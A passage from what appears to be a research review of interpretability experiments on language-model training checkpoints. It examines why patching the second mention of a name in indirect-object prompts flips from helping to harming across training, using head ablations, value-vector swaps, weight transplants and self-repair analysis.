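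In the official 160M model, 21 of 144 heads passed the screen, compared with 12 of 144 in the separately trained 160M model, 17 of 384 in 410M, and 22 of 128 in 1B. The frozen sets are the same sizes, so the ranking apparently didn't remove any heads. The choice therefore depends mainly on the signs from one set of prompts, and some heads may have passed by chance. Such heads shouldn't inflate the measured effect, because the final prompts are new, but they could dilute it.

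The screen can also miss harmful heads. If two heads copy the same name and either one is enough to cause the harm, replacing only one of them has little effect. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that their sets are complete or unique.

Only L8H2 and L11H11 appear in the sets for both 160M models. This overlap is about what we would expect by chance, which isn't a problem because a head's number has no fixed meaning across separate training runs.

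### Replacing their outputs

Replacing the frozen heads' outputs with their control means raised LD at all four floors, but the result for the three-name margin is weaker. The brackets give 95 percent intervals from the nested bootstrap:

| Model at its floor | ΔLD | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained 160M | +0.180 [0.004, 0.362] | +0.115 [−0.072, 0.292] |
| Official 160M | +0.804 [0.529, 1.132] | +0.501 [0.209, 0.846] |
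| Official 410M | +0.285 [0.179, 0.388] | +0.226 [0.103, 0.345] |
| Official 1B | +0.381 [0.165, 0.640] | +0.139 [−0.064, 0.404] |

The margin's interval includes zero for the separately trained 160M model and for the 1B model. In both, the right name gained on the repeated name, but it's less certain that the right name gained on its strongest rival. The less strict item-clustered intervals for the margin are above zero in all four models, including the separately trained 160M model [0.047, 0.184] and the 1B model [0.069, 0.208].

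Judging by the native LDs on the main prompts, the heads' effects would account for roughly all of the wrong preference at official 160M, 40 percent at 410M and 70 percent at 1B. These shares are approximate because the native LDs come from different prompts than the effects do.

This experiment is more specific than the S2 patch because it identifies a set of heads whose outputs do harm, but it doesn't show what those outputs contain. The result would be the same if the heads copied John's name, if they detected the repetition and raised the score of whichever name repeats, or if they lowered Mary's score.

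### Changing the name they read

The next experiment tests copying directly by changing what the heads read. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the frozen heads' value vectors at S1, taking the new ones from a prompt with a different name there and the same name at S2. In our example, the target and source could be:

- Target: "When Mary and **John** went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Source: "When Mary and **Alice** went to the store, John gave a drink to"

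The model still processes the target sentence, in which John repeats, but these heads now receive Alice's value vectors at S1. If the heads copy the name encoded in those vectors, John's logit should fall and Alice's should rise. If they only respond to the repetition, we have no reason to expect Alice's logit in particular to rise.

| Model at its floor | Repeated name's logit | Substituted name's logit | Three-name margin |
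|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained 160M | −0.478 | +0.550 | +0.412 [0.313, 0.518] |
| Official 160M | −2.025 | +2.257 | +0.972 [0.806, 1.137] |
| Official 410M | −0.732 | +0.754 | +0.596 [0.436, 0.742] |
| Official 1B | −0.364 | +0.417 | +0.212 [0.128, 0.315] |

The heads' support moved to the substituted name in every model, and that name gained about as much as the repeated name lost. This is better evidence of copying than the first experiment because copying predicts which name should rise. General damage to the heads could easily lower John's logit, but would be unlikely to raise the substituted name's logit by a similar amount in all four models.

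The two logits are more informative here than the margin, which could rise just because John's logit fell, as it also would if the heads stopped working. The statistical evidence is also somewhat stronger, since this experiment used six to eight templates instead of three or four, and all the margin's intervals exclude zero under both bootstraps. The effect sizes aren't comparable with those from the control means, because the two interventions change different things.

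A separate analysis supports the same conclusion. Dahiya and Blondin ranked heads by how strongly their outputs directly favour the repeated name over the right one at the floor. They then checked whether the top five attend to the repeated name and turn what they read there into a higher score for that name. Four of the five passed in official 160M, and all five passed in both 410M and 1B. All five top heads in official 160M are also in the frozen set of 21, even though the screen did not take into account how strongly heads write toward a name.

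### How copying could explain the effect at S2

The value replacement tests copying from S1, but the sign change is at S2. Simple copying could connect the two. If each mention of a name raises its score, John has an advantage over Mary because the sentence mentions him twice.

This predicts three of the results from random noise at the 160M floor. Noise at either mention of John raised LD, and noise at the only mention of Mary lowered it. Copying doesn't obviously predict the drop from noise at the token after S1, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

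Replacing the same heads' value vectors at S2 would be a more direct test. If the substituted name gained there too, that would show that these heads also copy from the position where the patching effect changes sign.

### Comparison with similar heads

In a model that prefers the wrong name, many kinds of damage can raise LD, so Dahiya and Blondin checked whether similar heads would have produced the same effect. They built 200 control sets, each with as many heads as the selected set. For each selected head, they looked for heads in the same layer with similar values on six measures:

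- attention from END to S1, to S2 and to IO (three measures)
- the length of the head's output vector at END
- how directly that output favours the repeated name
- how strongly the head's value vector at S1 depends on which name is there

They then replaced the outputs of every set in the same way, on the same new prompts, at the two 160M floors.

| Model and score | Selected heads | Range of the 200 control sets |
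|---|---|---|
| Official 160M, LD | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 |
| Official 160M, three-name margin | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 |
| Separately trained 160M, LD | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 |
| Separately trained 160M, three-name margin | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 |

In the official model, the selected heads had a far larger effect than any control set. Their effect here (+1.092) differs from the earlier +0.804 because the prompts are different. In the separately trained model, the selected heads had only a slightly larger effect on LD than the best control set, and at least one control set had a larger effect than they did on the margin metric.

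The reported tail probabilities only partly reflect this difference. The probability for LD is 0.005 in both models, although the selected heads beat the best control set by more than 1 in one model and by 0.003 in the other. With 200 control sets, 0.005 is about the lowest value this test can give. For the margin in the separately trained model, the probability is 0.015.

The wide gap in the official model could partly reflect poor matches. Each layer has only 12 heads, and the selected set includes four of those in layer 9. If the selected heads are the strongest copiers in their layers, the best remaining matches may be much weaker. The finding that the selected heads are unusual would still hold, but it would be less clear that the six measures fail to explain their effect. Reporting how close the matches were would help readers judge this.

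### Explanations that fit less well

A rival explanation is that the model gives a name an extra boost when its two mentions match. The interaction between the mentions would then be positive, but it was negative at the other three floors as well as at official 160M:

| Model at its floor | Interaction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained 160M | −1.250 | −1.324 to −1.179 |
| Official 160M | −1.052 | −1.122 to −0.986 |
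| Official 410M | −0.803 | −0.860 to −0.750 |
| Official 1B | −0.335 | −0.356 to −0.313 |

This doesn't contradict copying, because the second mention can still help John even if it adds less than it would alone.

Some of this shortfall could arise because a head that reads both mentions of John has to divide its attention between them. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the copying heads had also learned to divide it in a way that protects the right answer. They split the heads' attention equally between S1 and S2, keeping the total the same, and compared the result with that of the usual split.

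The difference in the three-name margin was below 0.02 in all seven comparisons, and in six of them it was in the opposite direction to the one learned protection predicts. Some of the intervals extend beyond 0.02, so a slightly larger effect is possible. The test may also have little power, because if the value vectors at both positions carry John's name, moving attention from one to the other won't change much.

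### Decodable and causal information

The remaining candidate is the repetition signal that the first account emphasised. When Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the direction that encodes it from the S2 activation at the official 160M floor, accuracy fell along with LD:

| Amount subtracted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.317 |
| 0.5 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 0.230 |

Random directions and a direction fitted to shuffled labels had little effect, so the decline isn't just a result of disturbing the activation. The repetition signal may even have helped slightly at the floor. But the test covers only one direction, and the model could also represent repetition in other ways.

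The probe therefore correctly detected information about repetition in the S2 activation, but this doesn't mean that the information caused the wrong answers. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test for this by removing a property from a model's activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. It found that in the language model BERT, how well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with that property's importance for the task.

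A weak probe result doesn't show that an activation is unimportant. In the middle layers of the counting model, Huang and Chang could change the answer by patching an object's activation, although a probe recovered little accurate information about the count from it. In the final layers, a probe predicted the count from the same positions with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

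Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the features most aligned with the probe may not be the ones that affect behaviour most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into many separate features, to compare the features most aligned with the probe to those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12 percent of the top features were the same.

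Removing the shared features changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed about 1 percent. Choosing features by activity as well as alignment with the probe raised the share of changed answers from 6.1 to 17.6 percent. A probe can therefore help researchers find candidate features, but only an intervention can show which ones the model uses.

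## Whether the component changed or the rest of the model did

The copying heads did harm at the floor, and replacing the same heads had a much smaller effect later in training. A head's effect on LD depends on its own weights, on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, and on the later layers that turn its output into logits. Training changes all three at once, so repeating a patch at two checkpoints can show that the effect changed, but not whether the change came from the heads or from the rest of the model.

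Suppose a head copies whichever name it attends to, and its weights stay the same throughout training. On a prompt where the correct answer is Mary, it attends to John early in training and copies his name. Later, other heads mark John as repeated, so it attends to Mary and copies her name instead. Its effect goes from harmful to helpful, even though only other parts of the model changed. The name movers in GPT-2 small depend on the S-inhibition heads in much this way.

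### A two-by-two test

A researcher can separate changes in a component from changes in the rest of the model by building hybrids of an early and a late checkpoint. The component can come from either checkpoint, and so can the rest of the model, which gives the two original models and two hybrids. The researcher runs the same patch on the component in all four and records ΔLD.

If the component is harmful in the early model and helpful in the late one, the crossed models distinguish four cases:

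| Early component in late surroundings | Late component in early surroundings | What explains the sign change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpful | The component changed |
| Helpful | Harmful | The surroundings changed |
| Harmful | Harmful | Both had to change |
| Helpful | Helpful | Either change was enough |

A head from a late checkpoint, placed in an early model, may depend on a signal that the early layers don't yet write, or that they write in a different direction. Its effect would then be close to zero, even though its weights have changed importantly. Swapping unrelated components between checkpoints as a control shows how much damage the mismatch does by itself. The researcher can also combine the four effects in the same way as INT, with checkpoints in place of prompts, to measure how much of the change requires both the component and the rest of the model to have changed.

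There are two ways to move a head between checkpoints. A *parameter transplant* copies the head's weights, and the receiving model computes the head's output from its own activations. An *activation graft* copies only the output the head produced at the other checkpoint on the same prompt. That output also depends on the other checkpoint's earlier layers, so a graft can't separate the effect of the head's weights from the effect of its inputs. Separating weights, inputs and later layers completely would take eight combinations instead of four.

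### The suppressing head

Dahiya and Blondin ran part of this test on the head that does most to lower John's score in the mature model. They replaced each head's output with its mean over the prompts and positions that share a sentence template, and chose the head whose replacement lowered LD the most. This was L8H9 in Pythia 160M, L12H12 in 410M and L11H0 in 1B. Replacing L8H9 lowered the mature 160M model's LD from 3.790 to 1.131 and its accuracy to 77.7 percent. The mature model therefore relies heavily on this head, but other components also raise the right name's score relative to the wrong one's.

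They then followed L8H9 backward through training, using the same head at every checkpoint. The last column shows how strongly the head's output at END points in the direction that raises the repeated name's logit, so a negative value means suppression.

| Step | Attention from END to S2 | Direct output toward the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
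| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (mature) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At the floor, L8H9 barely attends to S2. Our example sentence has 14 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give S2 about 0.07, several times as much as L8H9 does. By the next checkpoint, L8H9 puts most of its attention on S2.

Attention and output develop differently. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, the attention falls while the suppression more than triples. The 410M head shows a similar pattern: its attention to S2 drops from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at maturity, while its direct output goes from −0.246 to −2.105. A researcher who tracked only attention could conclude that this head was becoming less important.

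These measurements can't show what changed. Attention to S2 could rise because the head's query and key weights changed, or because earlier layers began writing something at S2 that the head could already attend to.

### Moving the mature weights into the floor model

For the transplant, Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's query, key, value and output weights, and the biases specific to that head, into the same head at the floor. They changed nothing else. The share of the gap closed is the gain in LD divided by the difference between the mature and floor LDs.

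| Model | LD at the floor | LD with the mature head | Accuracy with the mature head | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 68.7% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 89.3% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 81.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

In all three models, one mature head was enough to reverse the average preference. The same head with its floor weights had almost no effect in the same surrounding model, so the change in its weights must matter.

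The last column shows the result of transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once. This control makes it unlikely that transplanting just any mature weights would have produced the gain. But the random choice excluded the 20 heads that contribute most directly to the right name, which are the most likely to help, and each model had only one random set. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the suppressing head is the only one that could produce the gain.

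Other heads also contribute at 410M. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the eight heads that write the correct name most strongly as well, the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9 to 88.1 percent. Nine heads with mature weights therefore recovered most of the mature LD, while every other weight stayed at its floor value.

The transplant also doesn't show that weak suppression caused the wrong preference. The mature head could outweigh the harm from copying without affecting what caused that preference. The copying experiments are better evidence about the cause because they remove or redirect something the floor model was already doing.

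### Estimating the missing cell

Of the four combinations, only the floor head in the mature model is missing. We can estimate it by assuming the floor head would contribute as little there as the mean that Dahiya and Blondin used to replace the mature head. At 160M, this gives an LD of 1.131.

With this assumption, we can divide the rise in LD from the floor to maturity into three parts: the gain from changing only the head, the gain from changing only the rest of the model, and whatever remains when both change.

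| Model | Head only | Surroundings only | Remainder | Total rise in LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.60 | 1.88 | +1.06 | 4.54 |
| Pythia 410M | 2.58 | 2.04 | −0.82 | 3.80 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.53 | 2.18 | +0.07 | 3.77 |

At all three sizes, both the head and the rest of the model appear to contribute substantially. The remainder varies more across sizes. At 160M, the mature head contributes more in the mature model than at the floor, perhaps because the earlier layers supply better inputs. At 410M, it contributes less, perhaps because other mature heads already do some of the same work. At 1B, the two contributions are almost additive.

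This is only a rough estimate. The mean may keep some of the mature head's suppression, and the floor head could do harm in the mature model because it never trained with the other components in their mature state. Transplanting the floor weights into the mature model would let us measure the effect instead of assuming it.

### Grafting and scaling

The activation graft tests whether the floor model can use the mature head's output. At 160M, grafting that output raised LD by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for a control head whose output had a similar length. At 410M, the mature head's output raised LD by 0.752, while the control's lowered it by 0.351. The floor model's later layers can therefore already turn the mature head's output into a better answer.

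The grafts gained much less than the transplants, which raised LD by 1.602 and 2.578 at the same two sizes. This is surprising because the grafted output comes from a model that does the task well. The reason may be that a transplanted head computes its output from the floor model's own activations, while the grafted vector came from a model whose activations may be arranged differently. The experiments don't test this explanation, but the gap is a good reason to report transplants and grafts separately.

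Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the floor head already performed the mature head's function, but too weakly. They multiplied its output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. At 160M, the largest factor raised LD from −0.753 to only −0.535 and accuracy from 31.7 to 36.3 percent. At 410M, the same factor gave an LD of −0.590 and an accuracy of 32.7 percent. They conclude that the floor head is not a smaller version of the mature one.

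The conclusion is probably right, but scaling is weak evidence for it. The mature head's direct output toward the repeated name is about 180 times as large as the floor head's, so multiplying the floor head's output by 16 still leaves it far too small. LD also rose with each increase in scale, by about 0.015 per extra multiple at the upper end. If that rate continued, matching the transplant would take a factor of more than 100. The head's attention to S2 is stronger evidence, because scaling the output doesn't change where the head attends, and at the floor more than 99 percent of its attention is on other positions.

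### What the head receives

The mature head still depends on earlier layers. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output from the non-duplicate control and measured the suppressing head's attention to S2. In the 160M model, this attention was 0.93 before the replacement and 0.68 after it. It roughly halved in the two larger models, dropping to 0.16 in 410M (from 0.34) and to 0.28 in 1B (from 0.53). A head can therefore lose part of its function while its own weights stay fixed.

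To see how this influence reaches the head, they added only the first block's change directly to the head's input. This direct route accounted for exactly 0% of the effect on attention and less than 0.1% of the effect on LD. They conclude that the influence passes through components in between.

If they added the change to the head's query at END, the exact zero isn't informative. In Pythia, the attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer run in parallel, so the first layer's feed-forward block receives only the word at its own position. At END that word is "to" in both prompts, so the block's output there is the same and there is no change to add. Testing the head's keys at S2 would be more useful, because the words there differ.

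### Copying heads that become useful

The copying heads are an example of a sign change, but the suppressing head is not, because it goes from almost inactive to helpful. To compare copying and suppressing heads over training, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each group's outputs at END with outputs from a prompt that has the same name at S2 but a different one at S1. They then measured the change in the three-name margin. The suppressing group contained heads chosen at maturity, 14 in the released 160M model and 15 in the separately trained one, and both groups stayed fixed throughout.

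In the separately trained model, the copying group's harm was first clearly above zero at step 1,800, and the suppressing group's help at step 6,000. The order was the same in the released model, but there the copying group's effect later changed sign, so heads that had made the answer worse at the floor eventually made it better.

This could mean that the heads learned a different job, or that they still copy names but other heads now direct their attention to Mary. It could also result from choosing the heads at the floor, a bias that would make them look more like average heads later.

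The existing experiments cover only the two ordinary models, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither crossed combination has been tested for the copying heads. Putting the floor heads in the mature model is probably the more useful test to run first. If they are still harmful there, changing the rest of the model is not enough to make them useful. If they help, that change was enough, and the floor weights were never harmful in themselves.

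Such a test would have to transplant 21 of the model's 144 heads at once, so the mismatch between checkpoints could do more damage than it did with L8H9. Transplanting 21 similar heads from the same layers would help measure that damage. The researcher should also check which name the transplanted heads attend to, because a change in LD alone wouldn't show whether they had begun to copy the name Mary.

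### Heads that change jobs

Research on other tasks confirms that individual heads can lose one role and take up another. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues showed that a procedure can outlast the heads that perform it. They studied successor heads in the Pythia models, which make the next item in a sequence a more likely prediction, such as "12" after "11". This behaviour weakened later in training, but performance on the Greater-Than task, which uses these heads, did not fall. They suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the job, each with a larger effect.

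The early and final sets of induction heads that Xu identified overlap by only about a third. In Pythia 1B, three of the early heads lost the induction pattern and became *attention sinks*, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. When the induction pattern first appeared, disabling these three heads lowered accuracy on artificial repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, disabling them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, no different from the effect of disabling random heads in the same layers.

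A head could lose the induction pattern and still affect accuracy. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks, head L6H1 stopped showing the pattern and began to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Disabling it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training. Xu argues that the head had moved to a different step of the same procedure, because a model has to find the earlier copy before it can copy what followed. Another head, L3H15, never showed the induction pattern, but disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

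The evidence for this second kind of change comes from one training run of one model, and final accuracy on the artificial task was only about 4 to 5 percent. This evidence still shows why inspecting an attention pattern is a poor substitute for an intervention. Neither study swaps heads between checkpoints, so neither shows whether the heads' weights or their inputs caused the changes.

### Patching across checkpoints

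A crossed experiment needs a control for the mismatch between checkpoints. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used a crossed experiment to study how Olmo-3-7B adds numbers before and after the last stages of its training. The early checkpoint had finished supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The late one had also finished preference training and reinforcement learning.

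Dalton called the layers up to the patch the *writer* and the later layers the *reader*. Each could come from either checkpoint, which gave four combinations. The patched activations came from an addition problem with the opposite carry into one column, so the patch should have changed one digit of the answer.

Activations from another checkpoint could disturb the reader even if they carried the right information. As a control, Dalton also transferred the same writer's activations for the reader's own problem:

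carry effect = score with opposite-carry activations − score with same-problem activations.

The score is the log-probability of the digit that the opposite carry would give, minus that of the original digit. Both runs cross the same two checkpoints, so the subtraction removes the disturbance they share.

The patch failed its main test, on 64 problem pairs. When writer and reader came from the same checkpoint, the average carry effect was close to zero (−0.006 early and −0.016 late), and the patch never produced the complete answer implied by the new carry. On 15 pairs from naturally written reasoning, all four combinations of writer and reader had a positive effect on the digit, between 0.21 and 0.38 when Dalton patched at layer 27. Their interaction there was −0.025, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.030.

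Dalton treats these results as exploratory. The null interaction is weak evidence that the checkpoints encode carries the same way, because the patch didn't reliably control the carry.

Dalton also ran the crossed comparison with written reasoning instead of activations, giving each checkpoint complete reasoning written by itself or by the other on 100 addition problems. Switching from the early checkpoint's reasoning to the late checkpoint's raised accuracy from 89 to 96 percent in the early checkpoint and from 91 to 95 percent in the late one, so the text seems to matter whichever checkpoint reads it. The interaction, which is the late checkpoint's gain minus the early checkpoint's, was −3 points (interval −8 to 1). The interval is too wide to rule out a substantial difference between the two gains.

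The same design could test whether the reversal at S2 comes from the activation or from the layers that read it, which is not yet known. The researcher would take two S2 activations from each checkpoint, one from the John sentence and one from the Alice sentence, and insert each one separately into the later layers of every checkpoint. Subtracting the John result from the Alice result would give a ΔLD for each pair of supplying and receiving checkpoints. If the sign depended on which checkpoint supplied the activation, this would suggest that the S2 activation changed, whereas if it depended on which checkpoint received it, the later layers had probably learned to respond to it differently.

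### When later layers compensate

A head's measured effect can also change sign because the rest of the model reacts to the patch. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for a disabled head. They compare the total change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's *direct effect*, which is what its output contributes to the logit without passing through other components:

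self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right answer's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components have compensated for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. If they instead add 0.7, disabling the head raises the logit by 0.2, and the head looks harmful even though its direct contribution is helpful. Rushing and Nanda observed this overcorrection on some tokens. They found self-repair in models from several families, including Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, but the amount varied greatly from token to token.

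Compensation by the rest of the model could create a sign change across training. If a head's direct contribution stays at 0.5 and the compensation grows from 0.3 to 0.7, the effect of disabling the head goes from −0.2 to +0.2.

Even the last normalisation step can have this effect. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that depends on the stream's length. Disabling a head often shortens the stream, so *S* falls to *S′* and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda derive this formula for a head in the last layer:

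change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect.

The same formula applies to LD if we ignore constant terms. Suppose disabling a head removes a direct contribution of 0.05 to LD and makes *S*/*S′* equal to 1.02 at both checkpoints. The patch then changes LD by −0.07 when the native LD is −0.75 and by +0.03 when the native LD is +3.8. The head would appear to change from helpful to harmful even though its direct contribution stayed the same.

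This example runs in the opposite direction to the reversal at S2, and its effects are much smaller. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, but it could matter for heads with small effects.

A researcher can check for self-repair by measuring the head's direct effect, which means replacing the head's output while holding the outputs of all later components at their unpatched values. If the direct effect keeps its sign throughout training while the total effect changes sign, the difference comes from the later components, but it isn't necessarily self-repair. S-inhibition heads, for example, normally affect the output by changing what the name movers attend to, and this check would remove that contribution as well.

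### How to word the claims

Researchers who make a causal claim about a component should state the checkpoint at which they measured the effect. For a hybrid model, they should state both the checkpoint that supplied the component and the one that received it. Names for a component's role also depend on the checkpoint. L8H9 is called the suppressing head because of what it does at step 143,000, and using that name at step 2,000 suggests a function it barely had then.

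| Experiment | Supported wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One patch at the floor | "Replacing these heads' outputs raised LD at step 2,000." | "These are harmful heads." |
| The same patch at two checkpoints | "The effect of replacing the S2 activation changed sign between steps 2,000 and 143,000." | "The S2 activation changed from harmful information to useful information." |
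| A head traced backward | "The head that suppresses the repeated name at step 143,000 barely attended to S2 at step 2,000." | "The suppressing head was failing at step 2,000." |
| A transplant | "L8H9's weights from step 143,000 raised LD by 1.6 in the step 2,000 model." | "The model preferred the wrong name because L8H9 was immature." |
| Both crossed models, with the sign following the component | "On these prompts, the sign depended on which checkpoint supplied the head's weights." | "The rest of the model did not change." |

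## Where sign changes recur and what training produces them

The experiments on copying and suppressing heads cover three sizes of one model family. Dahiya and Blondin also looked for early harm in other Pythia sizes, in GPT-2 and OLMo models, and on three other tasks. Some of these tests don't include a mature checkpoint, so they can't show a sign change.

### Other sizes and families

In this table, "early" means the floor for Pythia, step 1,500 for GPT-2, and a checkpoint after about 4 billion tokens for OLMo.

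| Tested | Model | What the intervention replaces | ΔLD early | ΔLD at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Pythia 2.8B | The word at S2 (input edit) | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| Both ends | Pythia 6.9B | Residual stream at S2 | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Both ends | Pythia 12B | Residual stream at S2 | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| Both ends | GPT-2, first run | Output of the first feed-forward block | +1.123 | −4.081 |
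| Both ends | GPT-2, second run | Output of the first feed-forward block | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| Both ends | OLMo 1B | Residual stream at S2 | +0.0448 | −5.137 |
| Early only | Pythia 70M | Output of the first feed-forward block | +1.808 | |
| Early only | Pythia 160M | Output of the first feed-forward block | +0.769 | |
| Early only | Pythia 410M | Output of the first feed-forward block | +0.149 | |
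| Early only | Pythia 1B | Output of the first feed-forward block | +0.493 | |
| Early only | Pythia 1.4B | Output of the first feed-forward block | +0.371 | |

The effect changes sign in all six settings tested at both ends of training. In the other five, the first feed-forward block was harmful at the floor, but the experiment doesn't show whether it later became useful. The S2 patch's effect reverses at 160M, 410M and 1B, but the 70M and 1.4B models were not tested at maturity.

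Effect sizes aren't comparable across interventions, because an input edit changes everything the model computes from S2 onward, while a feed-forward patch changes only what one block adds to the stream. The five early-only rows share an intervention, but their effects don't follow model size. The patch removed about a quarter of the wrong preference at 410M and between 72 and 102 percent at the other four sizes.

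The evidence at 2.8B is weaker than it looks in the table. The native LD at the floor was −0.504, so the input edit left the LD close to zero, which the edit tends to do on balanced prompts whatever the model has learned. The S2 patches at 6.9B and 12B are more informative about where the model carries the information. Accuracy at step 2,000 was 32.3 percent at 6.9B and 42.0 percent at 12B. Dahiya and Blondin don't report the native LDs for these two models, so we can't tell how far erasing the preference would explain the effects.

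At the 2.8B floor, resampled feed-forward outputs raised accuracy from 29.7 to 60.3 percent, but mean outputs raised it only to 46.7 percent. Averaging smooths out details specific to one sentence, which may make the mean output harder for later layers to use. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each LD, so if both patches left most LDs near zero, a small difference between them could produce this gap. The comparison covers only the floor, and the choice of replacement might matter more or less at maturity.

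In both GPT-2 runs, the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name had little effect early in training. Replacing it changed LD by about −0.002 in each run at step 1,500, but by −1.928 and −1.506 at maturity. The order of events recurs even though the head is L10H10 in one run and L10H7 in the other. These runs include no test of copying heads, so the cause of the early harm in GPT-2 is still unknown.

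OLMo has the weakest early effect. The effect's interval, 0.0349 to 0.0549, excludes zero, so the sign change is statistically clear, but the effect at maturity is more than 100 times as large. The early model's accuracy was 43.7 percent. Dahiya and Blondin tested only one early OLMo checkpoint, so the model may prefer the wrong name more strongly at a different one.

### A shared reversal without a shared circuit

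Models that show the same reversal may still do the task in different ways. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, grouped the heads of fully trained models by their attention patterns and disabled one group at a time. Xu then measured the share of prompts on which the right name was the most likely next token.

Disabling the previous-token heads lowered this share by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B. In OLMo, disabling the S-inhibition heads did the most damage, lowering the share by 32 points. The models also differed on the Greater-Than task, in which the right answer is a year later than the one in the prompt. Disabling five heads chosen for that task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia and by 1 point in OLMo.

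Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is hard to reconcile with earlier work. The model ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on only 57 percent of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3 percent in the study by Wang and colleagues. Xu's baseline for Pythia 1B, 99.8 percent, agrees with other measurements, so the doubt applies mainly to GPT-2.

Xu also disabled Pythia 1B's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, and LD fell from +4.00 to −0.47. A mature model can therefore go back to preferring the repeated name when enough of its later heads are disabled. This result and the overshoot after the S2 patch would both make sense if copying continues throughout training and suppression normally outweighs it.

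### Other tasks

On Greater-Than, the effect of Dahiya and Blondin's patch, which inserts the activation from a different starting year, changed sign at all three sizes. The brackets give 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Effect at step 1,000 | Effect at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32.0% | +0.082 [0.017, 0.148] | −0.737 [−0.824, −0.651] |
| Pythia 410M | 55.3% | +0.097 [0.036, 0.158] | −0.667 [−0.747, −0.588] |
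| Pythia 1B | 26.7% | +0.319 [0.285, 0.356] | −0.733 [−0.819, −0.648] |

Copying could explain the early harm here too. If the war started in 1723, the ending "23" counts as wrong, so a model that repeats the starting year gets a low score. No experiment has tested this explanation.

The size of the late effect also depends on which years the experiment pairs. Suppose a mature model chooses endings later than whatever year the patch supplies. An activation from "87" would still lead it to endings above 23, while one from "05" would allow endings that are too early. A comparison between checkpoints therefore needs the same pairs at each one.

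The patching effect did not change sign for subject-verb agreement. In a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet", the model should continue with "are", although the nearer noun, called the *attractor*, is singular. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the attractor. The effect was +0.020 at step 256 (interval 0.018 to 0.023) and +0.022 at maturity (0.017 to 0.028).

They take this as evidence that causal roles do not change automatically. This negative result is useful, but the attractor, "cabinet", is not closely parallel to S2, the second "John". A mature model can use S2 to work out that the answer is Mary, whereas the grammatical number of "cabinet" is only a distraction, so we would expect removing it to help at every checkpoint. A patch at "keys", the noun the verb agrees with, would be a harder test.

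The computation can also change while the effect at the attractor stays stable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced agreement through the training of Pythia 1B. The model learned agreement early, but the main head carrying the subject's number changed from L15H7 to L13H7, and fewer neurons at the subject took part.

Accuracy dips further on the third task, factual recall, than on the naming task. An example prompt is "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Italy is Rome. The capital of France is", where the right answer is Paris and the competitor is Rome. Accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7 percent at maturity.

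Dahiya and Blondin chose a head that lowers the competitor's score in the mature model and traced it back through training. Replacing the head changed the score by −0.029 at step 2,000, by +0.044 at step 3,000 and by −1.330 in the mature model. This resembles the late development of the suppressing head in the naming task, but it isn't a convincing sign change because both early effects are close to zero.

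The copying tests were not run on factual recall, and its dip could have a different cause. Paris and Rome each appear once, so counting mentions would not favour Rome. But a model would favour Rome if it gave more weight to the most recent answer or copied whatever last followed "is".

### A common rule with a rare exception

To study how training could produce a reversal, Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. Most examples followed a copying rule, in which the answer is the last symbol:

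[x, y, z] → z

The rest were exceptions. If the last symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one:

[a, b, a] → b

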